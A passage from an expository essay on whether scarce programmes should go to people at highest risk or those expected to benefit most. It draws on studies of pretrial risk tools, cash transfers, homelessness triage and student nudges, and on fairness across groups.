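If the programme exists to protect the people in most danger, the risk rule is the natural choice, but the case for it depends on how much priority those people should have. Someone who thinks the worst-off come first, however much others lose, will accept 15 more bad outcomes to lower the highest risk from 80% to 75%. On a more moderate view, a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and the risk rule is better only if preventing a bad outcome in the high-risk group matters more than four times as much as preventing one in the other group.

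It also matters whether the people at highest risk are the worst-off. That is plausible if the outcome is sleeping on the street, but less so if it is a missed court date, since a defendant may be likely to miss court because he is careless rather than badly off.

A lottery suits a programme when all applicants have an equal claim to a place, or when its staff can't yet tell who would benefit. It also produces the data for a trial, so the programme could move to the benefit rule later.

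### What equal treatment of groups requires

Each way of allocating places has its own standard of equal treatment. Under the risk rule, people with the same untreated risk should have the same chance of a place, whatever their group. Under the benefit rule, people who would benefit equally should have the same chance. A lottery gives each group places in proportion to its number of applicants, a standard called statistical parity.

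A tool can therefore predict risk equally well for two groups while the programme helps one of them much more. Suppose Groups A and B each have 200 members, and 80 in each would have the bad outcome without help. In each group, the tool flags 50 people for a place, including 30 of the 80, so recall, precision and false positive rates are the same for both. But the programme meets when most of Group B is at work, so it prevents 15 bad outcomes in Group A and only 5 in Group B.

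An auditor who looked only at the tool's errors would find nothing wrong. The programme could equalize the benefit by giving Group A 25 places and Group B 75. If each place still prevented as many bad outcomes as before, the programme would prevent 7.5 bad outcomes in each group, or 15 in total instead of 20. Holding some of the meetings in the evening might help Group B more without taking places from Group A.

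*Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) gives a reason to look for the cause of such a gap before changing any thresholds. Most agencies can only offer or recommend help, so the benefit depends on whether people take it up and how much it then helps them. Zhou studied reminders to people who had to renew their food benefits under SNAP, a US federal programme. Sending reminders where they seemed most effective could create a large racial gap in who kept their benefits. Among nonwhite recipients, responding to a reminder was less closely linked to how much the person stood to gain from the food benefits. Changing the threshold would not make renewal easier, so Zhou suggests redesigning the outreach or helping people through the process.

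### Whether people at higher risk gain more

The conflict would disappear if the people at highest risk always benefited most. Prison and probation services often work on that assumption. The "risk principle" of the risk-needs-responsivity framework reserves the most intensive programmes for people at higher risk. Liu and colleagues quote similar guidance for pretrial services, which directs scarce resources to "people assessed as the least likely to succeed".

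Arithmetic gives the principle some support. A programme can reduce a 10% risk by at most 10 percentage points, but it can reduce an 80% risk by much more. If a programme cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, a person at 80% sees a drop of 20 points and a person at 20% a drop of only 5. An intensive programme could also harm a low-risk person, for instance by making it harder to keep a job.

But this result depends on assuming that the programme cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. Suppose instead that it halves everyone's odds of the bad outcome. A 90% risk then falls to 82%, a 50% risk to 33% and a 10% risk to 5%. People in the middle gain the most, because those at highest risk have so many problems that halving their odds still leaves the bad outcome likely. Only evidence about the programme itself can show which pattern is right.

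Liu and colleagues describe a test of the assumption that people at highest risk benefit most from help. In US unemployment insurance, officials scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. In 2003, Black and co-authors reported that their model predicted the length of claims better than models in other states, but the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

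### Reminders to students

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the two rules using a randomised experiment at the City University of New York. The 2017 experiment covered 25,167 community college students who had not yet renewed their federal financial aid applications. Half of them, chosen at random, received texts and emails urging them to apply, on top of the college's usual messages. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from about 37% to 43%.

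Because the reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the university had sent reminders to a different half of the students.

| Who gets the reminders | Share applying by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% |
| The half least likely to apply without them | about 38.5% |
| A random half | about 40% |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 41.2% |

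Giving priority to the students least likely to apply worked worse here than choosing students at random. A text message can prompt a student who was already close to applying, but it does little for one who has left college. Students who had dropped out by the time of the campaign did respond less. Athey and colleagues got the best results by starting with students who had a moderate chance of applying and leaving those with the lowest chance until last.

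This is good evidence against assuming that the people at highest risk benefit most, but the intervention was very weak. A counsellor who sat down with each student and filled in the form might have helped the least likely applicants most. Athey and colleagues expect the relationship between risk and benefit to differ from case to case.

### Cash for households in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a stronger intervention, a charity's cash grants to poor households in rural Kenya. They had data on 4,749 eligible households from an experiment that varied when households received the grants. They used easily collected facts, such as household size, to predict how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would add. They then compared two overlapping groups, the half of households predicted to be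 poorest and the half predicted to gain most.

Without the grant, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half that gained most. But the grant's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most than in the poorest half. Young and old heads of household were more likely to be in the poorest half, and middle-aged ones in the half that gained most. Households with large gains were also more likely to have applied for a loan in the past year, which suggests they had a use for money they could not borrow.

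Haushofer and colleagues considered a planner who values an extra shilling of consumption more when the household is poorer, and they varied how much more. Even with a fairly strong preference for the poor, the planner chose at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest ones. In the published version (2025), they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

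The results also depended on which outcome was measured. The poorest households seemed to gain more on a survey index of food security. Haushofer and colleagues discount this because every household got the same sum and the index seemed to reflect food per person, which makes gains look smaller in large households. When they measured a household's total food consumption instead, the poorest gained less, as with the other outcomes. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to raise total consumption, but a programme meant to prevent hunger might reasonably be judged on food per person.

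### Housing for homeless people

The choice is starkest in homelessness services, which have far fewer homes than applicants. Many US communities used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), developed by the firm OrgCode in 2013. The US housing department had told cities to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first, and the VI-SPDAT was free to download. A caseworker spends about an hour asking about the person's history and about risks that carry a stigma. Raji and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of the person's chance of returning to homelessness within two years without more housing support, so giving priority to high scorers is a clear case of the risk rule.

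Giving priority to the most vulnerable is easy to defend here, since a person without a home may die on the street. But the VI-SPDAT questionnaire seems to have failed the risk rule's own standard, which requires equally vulnerable people to get equal priority. Liu and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether it predicts returns to homelessness, and later evaluations suggested that it missed some people's vulnerability and gave worse results for certain groups. OrgCode then announced that communities should phase it out.

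Even a more accurate questionnaire would not show what kind of housing would help each person. One applicant may need a permanent home with a support worker, while another needs only a few months' rent. Raji and colleagues cite several studies for the view that scarce support prevents the most homelessness when it goes to those who would benefit most, including Kube and Das's 2019 case study of allocating homelessness services by predicted outcomes. Liu and colleagues add that later work by Kube and co-authors compared such allocations with existing practice and weighed total benefit against equity.

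### Electronic monitoring in Cook County

Students, poor households and homeless people generally want what the programme offers. Defendants generally don't want electronic monitoring before trial, so the case for selecting those at highest risk is weaker. Priority for the worst-off is a reason to give high-risk people something good, but not to put ankle monitors on them. A court needs evidence that monitoring works to justify imposing it.

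Liu and colleagues estimated how supervision affected missed court dates in Cook County, where the grid based on PSA scores recommended it for people at higher risk. Supervision seemed to work slightly better for people at higher risk, which gives the risk principle some support. But among people at similar risk, it worked better for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones. A single threshold would therefore place the same burden on people with the same score, while helping Black and Hispanic defendants less. Liu and colleagues warn that these estimates are too uncertain to base a policy on.

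Zhou used the same county's records to look for a better grid. The grid sets whether to recommend strict supervision for each combination of the scores for missing court and for new arrest. Zhou chose these recommendations to reduce both missed court dates and the use of supervision, counting one missed date as equal to five people under supervision. The new grid could recommend strict supervision for no more than 18% of people, about the share under the existing grid, and had to treat higher scores at least as strictly as lower ones.

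The old grid always gave the same recommendation for the same scores, so the records do not show how judges would have responded to a different recommendation. Zhou assumed that judges' responses change gradually from one score to the next, and that recommending supervision never makes it less likely. Zhou then calculated the largest racial gap in supervision consistent with those assumptions. This maximum was 5.7 percentage points under the old grid and 2.5 points under the new one, with little increase in missed court dates. Using separate grids for different ages reduced it to between 2.2 and 2.3 points.

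The new grid reduced the gap without any explicit penalty for racial disparity. This supports the view that some of the disparity came from choosing people by their risk rather than by the expected effect of supervision. The result depends on the assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. When Zhou allowed for moderate violations of this assumption, the worst-case gap was about 2.6 points. The study also covered only people whom judges had released, so it cannot show whether monitoring kept anyone out of jail.

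### Noisy estimates of benefit

The most practical objection to the benefit rule is that effects are harder to estimate than risks. Suppose researchers have records of 200 similar people who got no help, and about half of them had the bad outcome. The standard error of their estimated risk is about 3.5 percentage points. If 100 of the 200 had instead received help, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 7 points, twice as large. Effects are also usually smaller than risks, so the errors distort the ranking more. The difference between the effects in two such groups has a standard error of 10 points, which is enough to hide most of the differences a programme would want to act on.

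Even in the large New York experiment, the method that Athey and colleagues used to estimate individual effects exaggerated how much those effects differed between students. They did better with a simpler model, which predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder and then assumed that the reminder changed everyone's odds by the same factor. Reminding the half of students chosen this way achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 68% for the half chosen by the first method. The simpler model works only if its assumption about the odds is roughly right, and it took an experiment to check that.

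A poor method can also lead programme staff to believe they are following the benefit rule when they are not. In Kenya, ordinary regression selected poorer households than the more specialised method did, but those households gained much less than the regression had predicted.

A programme can select roughly the right people without knowing exactly how much each would benefit, which partly weakens the objection. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Casacuberta and Hardt that learning a good allocation can take less data than estimating how effects differ between people. But a programme that has never run a trial may have no usable estimates. It can then select the people at highest risk or hold a lottery, which would also produce the missing evidence.

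### Benefit and past advantage

Even an accurate estimate of benefit may be an unfair basis for giving out places, because it measures what a programme achieves under present conditions. A training course does more for people who have childcare, a car and employers willing to hire them. If places go to those expected to benefit most, people who lack these things because of past discrimination will miss out on places as well. Haushofer and colleagues acknowledge that households headed by women, migrants and members of minorities may gain less from cash because they don't have the same market opportunities as others.

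The same pattern has the opposite effect when the intervention is a burden. If monitoring improves court attendance more among white defendants, choosing by benefit assigns more of the monitoring to them. Whether choosing by benefit widens or narrows the gap between groups therefore depends on whether people want the intervention.

One option for supportive programmes is to use each rule for a different kind of help. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that would gain most from it while working to remove the barriers that hold back the poorest. Raji and colleagues treat a small effect among the worst-off as a sign that the intervention needs to change, perhaps to offer them more intensive help. In the example with 100 places, the people at 80% risk may need something stronger than a programme that lowers their risk by five points.

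### More places or better predictions

The choice between the rules matters less when a programme is very small or very large. With only five places, the benefit rule in the example prevents one bad outcome on average, and the risk rule prevents a quarter of one. With 200 places, the city doesn't have to choose between the rules. A city that used the risk rule could still prevent 20 bad outcomes by paying for 175 places, because the last 75 would go to people at 50% risk.

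Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared the value of more places with that of better predictions. They used a measure that Perdomo had introduced in 2024, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from more places / gain from better predictions

The agency should pay for places rather than better predictions if the cost of the places divided by the cost of the better predictions is less than this ratio. If the ratio is 3, for example, places are the better investment if they cost less than three times as much as the improvement in prediction.

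Their case study used records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of their spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for predictions of this kind. If the agency could support 10% of jobseekers, it would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed by using the model. Even with a perfect model, it would reach only two-thirds of them, because there would not be enough places for the rest. If it could support 25% of jobseekers, it would reach 56% of the long-term unemployed with the actual model.

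Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that adding places usually helps more than an equally large improvement in the model's accuracy. The main exceptions are when the model predicts almost nothing or is already nearly perfect. They also tried a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper. It found 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model, and the agency could make up that loss by adding places.

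These results measure success by how many people in need the agency reaches, not by how much the support helps them. They also assume that support does no harm to people who do not need it. They therefore apply to supportive programmes that follow the risk rule, and do not justify expanding detention or monitoring.

In the 2026 follow-up, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that the answer also depends on the programme's aim. They simulated cash transfers in Ethiopia using survey data on 4,694 households. A programme could spend its money on $100 transfers or on $13 surveys, which show how poor a household is likely to be. If the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme that had surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% of them was already dividing its money well. With a larger budget, it should expand surveys and transfers together.

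They then used a standard formula from economics in which money is worth more to poorer households. With the setting they chose, $100 for a household living on $500 a year counts about seven times as much as $100 for one living on $1,000. Under this formula, the same programme should have spent more on surveys and less on transfers, because finding the very poorest mattered much more. The formula also brings the two rules closer together, because the poorest households may also be the ones that benefit most if benefit means a gain in welfare rather than in consumption.

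## What happens to people when risk tools are used

Comparisons between more places and better predictions assume that an agency acts on its scores as planned. A score affects a person only if an official decides differently because of it and the new decision changes what happens next. Suppose a score changes 10% of a court's decisions, and a fifth of the people affected come to court when they would otherwise have missed it. The court gains two appearances for every 100 defendants. A more accurate score adds to that gain only if it raises the share of decisions changed or the share of affected people who appear as a result. Two groups with equally accurate scores can also fare differently, because officials may follow the scores more often for one group or the intervention may work better for it.

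The evidence on these steps is thin and mostly discouraging. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, describes the tools' effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent". According to Raji and colleagues, the evidence that tools improve social outcomes is slim or inconsistent.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The most direct test of a risk tool in an American court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated PSA scores for people at their first hearing after arrest. They gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail, which a person has to pay to leave jail.

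*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* covers 1,891 cases from the first year, one per person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly updated version of the same data. The percentages below come from the counts in the two papers.

| | Judge had no scores (943 cases) | Judge had the scores (948 cases) |
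|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended | 36% | 35% |
| Cash bail imposed | 25% | 26% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond, white people | 77% | 75% |
| Signature bond, non-white people | 73% | 74% |
| Signature bond, women | 79% | 84% |
| Signature bond, men | 74% | 72% |

The risk scores changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. Judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation somewhat more often but imposed cash bail at almost the same rate. The racial gap in signature bonds narrowed a little and the gap between women and men widened, though either change could be due to chance in a sample of this size. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* treats the wider gender gap as suggestive and reports little effect on racial differences, even among people who would respond to bail in the same way.

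It is harder to tell whether the decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows what people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the two halves of the trial despite this. In the first version of the data, 52.4% of people whose judge had no scores got a signature bond and committed no recorded crime, compared with 53.1% of people whose judge had them. Since cases were in effect divided at random, the share of people who would commit no recorded crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both halves. If that share is 72%, judges imposed cash bail needlessly on 19.6% of people without the scores (72 − 52.4) and on 18.9% with them (72 − 53.1). The 72% is a guess, but any other figure gives the same difference of 0.7 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce. In their own analysis, Ben-Michael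 and colleagues found no significant change in needless bail or in missed risks, for white or non-white people.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Judges responded to the scores. When a person had a new-arrest score of 5, judges who saw the score gave a signature bond 45% of the time, compared with 58% for judges who did not see it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of people whose judge had the scores were involved in new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

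Griffin and colleagues give two likely explanations but are certain of neither. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently under cash bail than under a signature bond.

The second explanation would be enough by itself. If the scores change 6% of decisions and bail changes the behaviour of 5% of the people affected, three people in every 1,000 behave differently. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of cases to detect that. Even a perfect score could not have changed the behaviour of more than 5% of people through bail.

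The trial was limited to one county, and the same judges handled cases with and without the printout. They may have learned how the PSA weighs a person's record and used the same weighting in cases without the printout, which would hide part of the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges, and shows that a trial's design can change the tool's estimated effect on their decisions.

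### If judges had always followed the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate from the trial that if judges had followed every recommendation, more people would have got cash bail needlessly, with an especially large increase among non-white people. Judges did better than the recommendations if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as failing to prevent a new crime. At lower ratios, it is unclear from the data which did better. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts.

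This result does not necessarily contradict the New York bail simulation, in which an algorithm outperformed judges. That simulation could hold the jailing rate constant and let the algorithm choose whom to jail. In Dane County, the recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges without the scores imposed it in 25%. A recommendation combines a score with a threshold that someone in the county chose, and a higher threshold would have produced less harsh recommendations from the same scores. The result is therefore a reason to distrust the county's recommendations, but not necessarily the way the scores rank people.

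### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky offers a way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Its judges could already see whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk when the state legislature began recommending, in June 2011, no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the questionnaire used to assign these levels, which has 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, more than any other answer, and a score of 14 or more means high risk. In the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges chose not to set money bail in only 32% of those.

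*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. The share without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, among low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise among high-risk cases.

Albright then compared people who scored just below and just above the threshold of 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. They had already been 6.5 points more likely before the law, because judges saw a different risk label and because more of the people just above the threshold had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation, a rise of about 40% for people who would otherwise have had a 16% chance of avoiding money bail. The law also required judges to consider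 the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for people near the threshold.

Albright argues that the law reduced the blame judges could expect if someone they released without bail went on to commit a crime, because they could point to the legislature's recommendation. The state did not change how it calculated the scores, so an audit of the questionnaire would have missed a policy that greatly changed how judges treated people with the same score.

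The change in bail did much less to get people out of jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. The increase may have been small partly because some people who no longer had to pay bail could have paid it. Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of the law in 2018, found that missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases.

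White defendants seem to have benefited more than Black defendants. Among people with low or moderate scores, the recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, a gap of 3.3 points would have remained because more Black defendants had high scores.

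It is less clear why the law did not benefit Black and white defendants equally. Judges may have overridden the recommendation more readily for Black defendants, or judges in mostly white counties may have followed it more often for everyone. Stevenson's study supports the second explanation, at least for detention, since it found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for regional trends. Under either explanation, statewide equality in the scores would not have been enough to make the benefits equal.

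### Judges who override the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, used bail cases from one US city to test how well judges correct mistaken risk scores, a safeguard that some people cite in defence of the tools. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

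This is strong evidence against relying on discretion as a general safeguard, but it also shows that some judges know something useful that the score leaves out. A rule forbidding overrides would prevent them from using that knowledge. The study did not randomize who saw the scores, so it compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's rather than comparing decisions made with and without the scores. It also measures success by misconduct before trial, which leaves out much of what detention does to people.

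Judges' own interests also affect how they use the scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant when they were about to face re-election. They returned to their usual practice soon after the vote, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A defendant's chance of going to jail therefore depended partly on the election date, an effect that measuring the score's errors would not detect.

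In sentencing, judges may also ignore a score for good reasons. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more often. Many judges think young people are less to blame for their crimes. If a sentence is meant partly to give people what they deserve, this leniency is not a mistake, although it makes the tool look less effective at preventing crime.

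### What detention does

The evidence for the second step, from decisions to outcomes, is better when the decision is detention. McKay reports that a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not pay bail of $7,500. Researchers cannot measure the effects of such detention simply by comparing people held in jail with those released, because judges jail people who seem more likely to cause trouble.

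Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's 2018 study of Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County estimated the effects of pretrial detention by using the almost random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. For people whose detention depended on which judge they got, release lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. It also made them more likely to have a formal job some years later. Detention had no net effect on crime, because it prevented some offences before trial but led to more after the case ended.

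These estimates apply only to borderline defendants, whom some judges would jail and others would release. A change of threshold is most likely to affect how these defendants are treated, so the estimates are useful for judging a risk tool.

The usual error rates do not measure how detention affects the people who are jailed. A jailed person who would have missed a hearing does not count as a false positive, but may still plead guilty to get out of jail and then struggle to find work. Suppose a court jails 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 in each would have caused no trouble. Precision is the same for both groups. If 20 people in the first group and five in the second lose their jobs because they were detained, an auditor who counts only wrong flags would miss the difference.

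Results from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, fit these findings. After the county stopped requiring cash bail for most misdemeanours, the share of people jailed until their case ended fell from over 60% to about 10%, and there were fewer convictions, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. Because this was not an experiment, other changes in the county may explain part of the fall in convictions.

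### Supervision and court reminders

Philadelphia's probation department tested risk scores for a different purpose, to reduce the burden of supervision. In a trial that Geoffrey Barnes and co-authors published in 2010, the department used a forecasting model to identify low-risk people on probation or parole. It then randomly assigned 1,559 of them to ordinary supervision or to supervision with about half as many office visits. Over the next year, about 15% of each group were charged with a new crime.

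This is good evidence that the department could safely reduce supervision for these people, but it doesn't show that the score was needed, because people at higher risk were not in the trial and might have done just as well with fewer visits. A later trial in Philadelphia, by Jordan Hyatt and Barnes, supports that possibility. People at high risk who had intensive supervision were charged with new crimes about as often as those with ordinary supervision, but they were more likely to break the rules of supervision and to go to jail. Such a programme puts an extra burden on everyone in it, whether they were flagged rightly or wrongly, with no sign that this prevents crime.

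Court-date reminders have a better record. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah studied people in New York City who had a summons for a low-level offence. They reported in 2020 that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13%, and that text messages, tested in a randomised trial, reduced them by 21%.

Another trial, in Santa Clara County, California, covered 5,709 clients of the public defender. Judges issued warrants over missed court dates for 12.1% of clients who got no automated texts and 9.7% of those who did. Missed dates sent 6.6% of the first group to jail and 5.2% of the second, so the texts kept about 14 people out of jail for every 1,000 clients. The texts made missed court dates, which a judge might try to prevent with detention, less common without requiring detention or predictions about who would miss court.

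Reminders cannot help with every obstacle. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* describes a survey of people jailed on warrants for missing court in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah. Most gave more than one reason for missing court. The survey covered transport and childcare as well as whether people had known the date. A text message does not help a parent who knows the date but has no childcare. If such problems are more common in one group, reminders could reduce missed dates in every group and still widen the gap between them.

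### Early warnings for students

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts for schools which students are unlikely to graduate on time. Juan Perdomo and co-authors studied nearly a decade of its records in 2023 and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. To estimate its effect, they compared students whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff for a warning label. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be evidence that the warning helped. The label may have increased graduation by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

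This comparison measures the label's effect only on students near the threshold. It cannot show whether the system helped students far above it, or whether schools that used the warnings well got better results than schools that ignored them. Perdomo and co-authors also found that information about students' schools and districts could have directed help about as efficiently as the individual scores. Where a school has a high dropout rate, the state could support the whole school without predicting which students will leave.

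The system's errors also differed by race. The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that, among students the system predicted would not graduate on time, the share who did graduate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. By the usual standards, that is a very large failure of predictive parity. Whether it harmed Black students depends on what their teachers did with the warnings. A student might have got extra tutoring she did not strictly need, or a teacher might have come to expect less of her. The study of graduation rates cannot show which of these happened.

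Georgia State University got clearer results from a programme that combined predictions with advisers who had time to act on them. Liu and colleagues report that the programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial compared the whole package with the university's ordinary advising, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the predictions. The same project ran at ten other universities, and an earlier evaluation had found no clear gain across the whole group. A university that bought only the software would have little reason to expect Georgia State's result.

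Predicting who will benefit, rather than who is at risk, is not enough on its own, because officials can ignore that kind of prediction as well. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which randomly selected caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each unemployed person. The caseworkers largely ignored its advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the advice was good.

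### READI Chicago

READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) tried to reach men at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Its aim resembled that of the Strategic Subject List, but READI gave men an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. An algorithm chose some of the men, outreach workers who knew their neighbourhoods referred others, and some came from jails and prisons.

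Monica Bhatt, Sara Heller and co-authors evaluated the programme in a randomised trial of 2,456 men, published in 2024. The men referred were in extreme danger. The comparison group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. Of the men offered the programme, 55% took it up.

The main outcome, an index that combined three measures of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes they had tested.

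Men referred by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims of such violence 43% less often. Both results remained significant after the same adjustment, and the researchers had planned in advance to examine this group. The gains were concentrated among the men in the group with the highest predicted risk.

One explanation is that outreach workers could tell who was ready for the programme, which a score based on arrests and victimisation cannot measure. If so, the algorithm predicted risk while the outreach workers judged readiness, and the programme worked best for men identified by both. This result comes from one part of one trial, and the outreach workers may have helped the men they referred in other ways. Nearly all the men were Black, so the trial could not compare effects between racial groups.

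The trial also cannot isolate the algorithm's contribution, because it randomized who got the offer, not how the men were found. It is still useful to compare with the police's Strategic Subject List, because an error in READI's algorithm could give a man a job offer he did not need, whereas an error in the police list could send officers to a man's home.

### Equal error rates and fair outcomes

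None of these studies shows that a tool with equal error rates produced fair outcomes, or that one with unequal error rates produced unfair ones. To show either, researchers would have to measure the tool's errors in each group and compare how each group fared with and without it. Most audits only measure the errors, and most trials are too small to compare each group's outcomes well.

The PSA comes closest to having both kinds of evidence. Researchers validating the tool in Fulton County found no sign that it gave people of colour higher scores than their outcomes justified, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the PSA. In Dane County, the tool made no significant difference to racial fairness. But the two findings come from different places, and the Fulton County finding concerns something closer to calibration than to equal false positive rates. The Dane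 County finding is also not evidence for or against equalising error rates as a way to achieve fairness, because the scores made little difference to anyone's outcomes.

A tool's fairness may not match the fairness of the decisions judges make with it. In Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants was almost three times what the tool's recommendations alone would have produced. Judges could have created a gap even if the recommendations had none. A tool with unequal errors may also reduce a disparity, if the judges who adopt it had been making worse errors on their own. The comparison that matters to a defendant is therefore between decisions made with the tool and decisions made without it.

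### Whether weak results count against the prediction

Supporters of risk tools can blame these disappointing results on the interventions, or on officials who ignored the scores, rather than on the tools. In Dane County, even perfectly accurate scores could have done little if bail deters hardly anyone. In Kentucky, judges did not follow the recommendations, which prevented most of the possible increase in releases.

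The reply is logically correct, and it matters because an ignored score and an ineffective intervention need different remedies. A trial could separate these causes by randomising both the score and the support. For example, a college could randomly assign students to four groups, with a risk score, extra advising, both or neither, and give every adviser the same number of hours.

| | Ordinary advising | Extra advising |
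|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 50% graduate | 55% graduate |
| Risk score | 50% graduate | 60% graduate |

In these invented results, the score is useless by itself but doubles the gain from extra advising. The score would look worthless in a trial that compared using the score alone with using neither the score nor extra advising. In a trial that compared using both with using neither, as trials of whole programmes do, the score would appear to produce a gain that came partly from the advisers.

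But the reply gives a county little reason to keep using a tool that has not helped. A court deciding whether to show judges the PSA has to base that decision on the judges, budget and forms of bail it has. The scores might be valuable with better options, which is a reason to try those options. The reply also supports the claim by Barabas and colleagues that people should judge risk tools by the interventions they lead to, because it implies that accurate prediction is not enough.

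How much a weak result should count also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If an early warning system has no measurable effect, the state has probably wasted some money, and it may reasonably try the warnings again with more advisers. People under intensive supervision spend months reporting to an officer, and some go to jail for breaking the rules. If the supervision has no measurable effect on crime, they have gone through this for no demonstrated benefit, and the department would need new evidence before imposing intensive supervision on anyone else, however accurately it could predict who would reoffend.

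## Whether some uses of risk prediction should be replaced or refused

If a trial shows that a form of supervision has no effect, a court can stop using it. Some critics think no trial or audit could justify certain uses of a risk score, because acting on the score wrongs the person even if the tool is accurate and the intervention works. They mostly object to using scores to detain people or lengthen their sentences.

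In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) suggests a way to recognise such objections. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and to consider whether using it would then have been just. He leaves the question open, but complains that the dispute over error rates has drawn attention away from it.

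### Jailing people for what they might do

Suppose a tool correctly estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 60% chance of committing a violent offence before trial, and its error rates are equal for every racial group. If the court jails all 100, an auditor would count 60 correct flags and 40 wrong ones. But someone who objects to "precrime", Narayanan's word for jailing people to pre-empt a crime, would say the court has wronged all 100, because none of them has committed the predicted offence and the 60 correctly flagged could still have decided against it.

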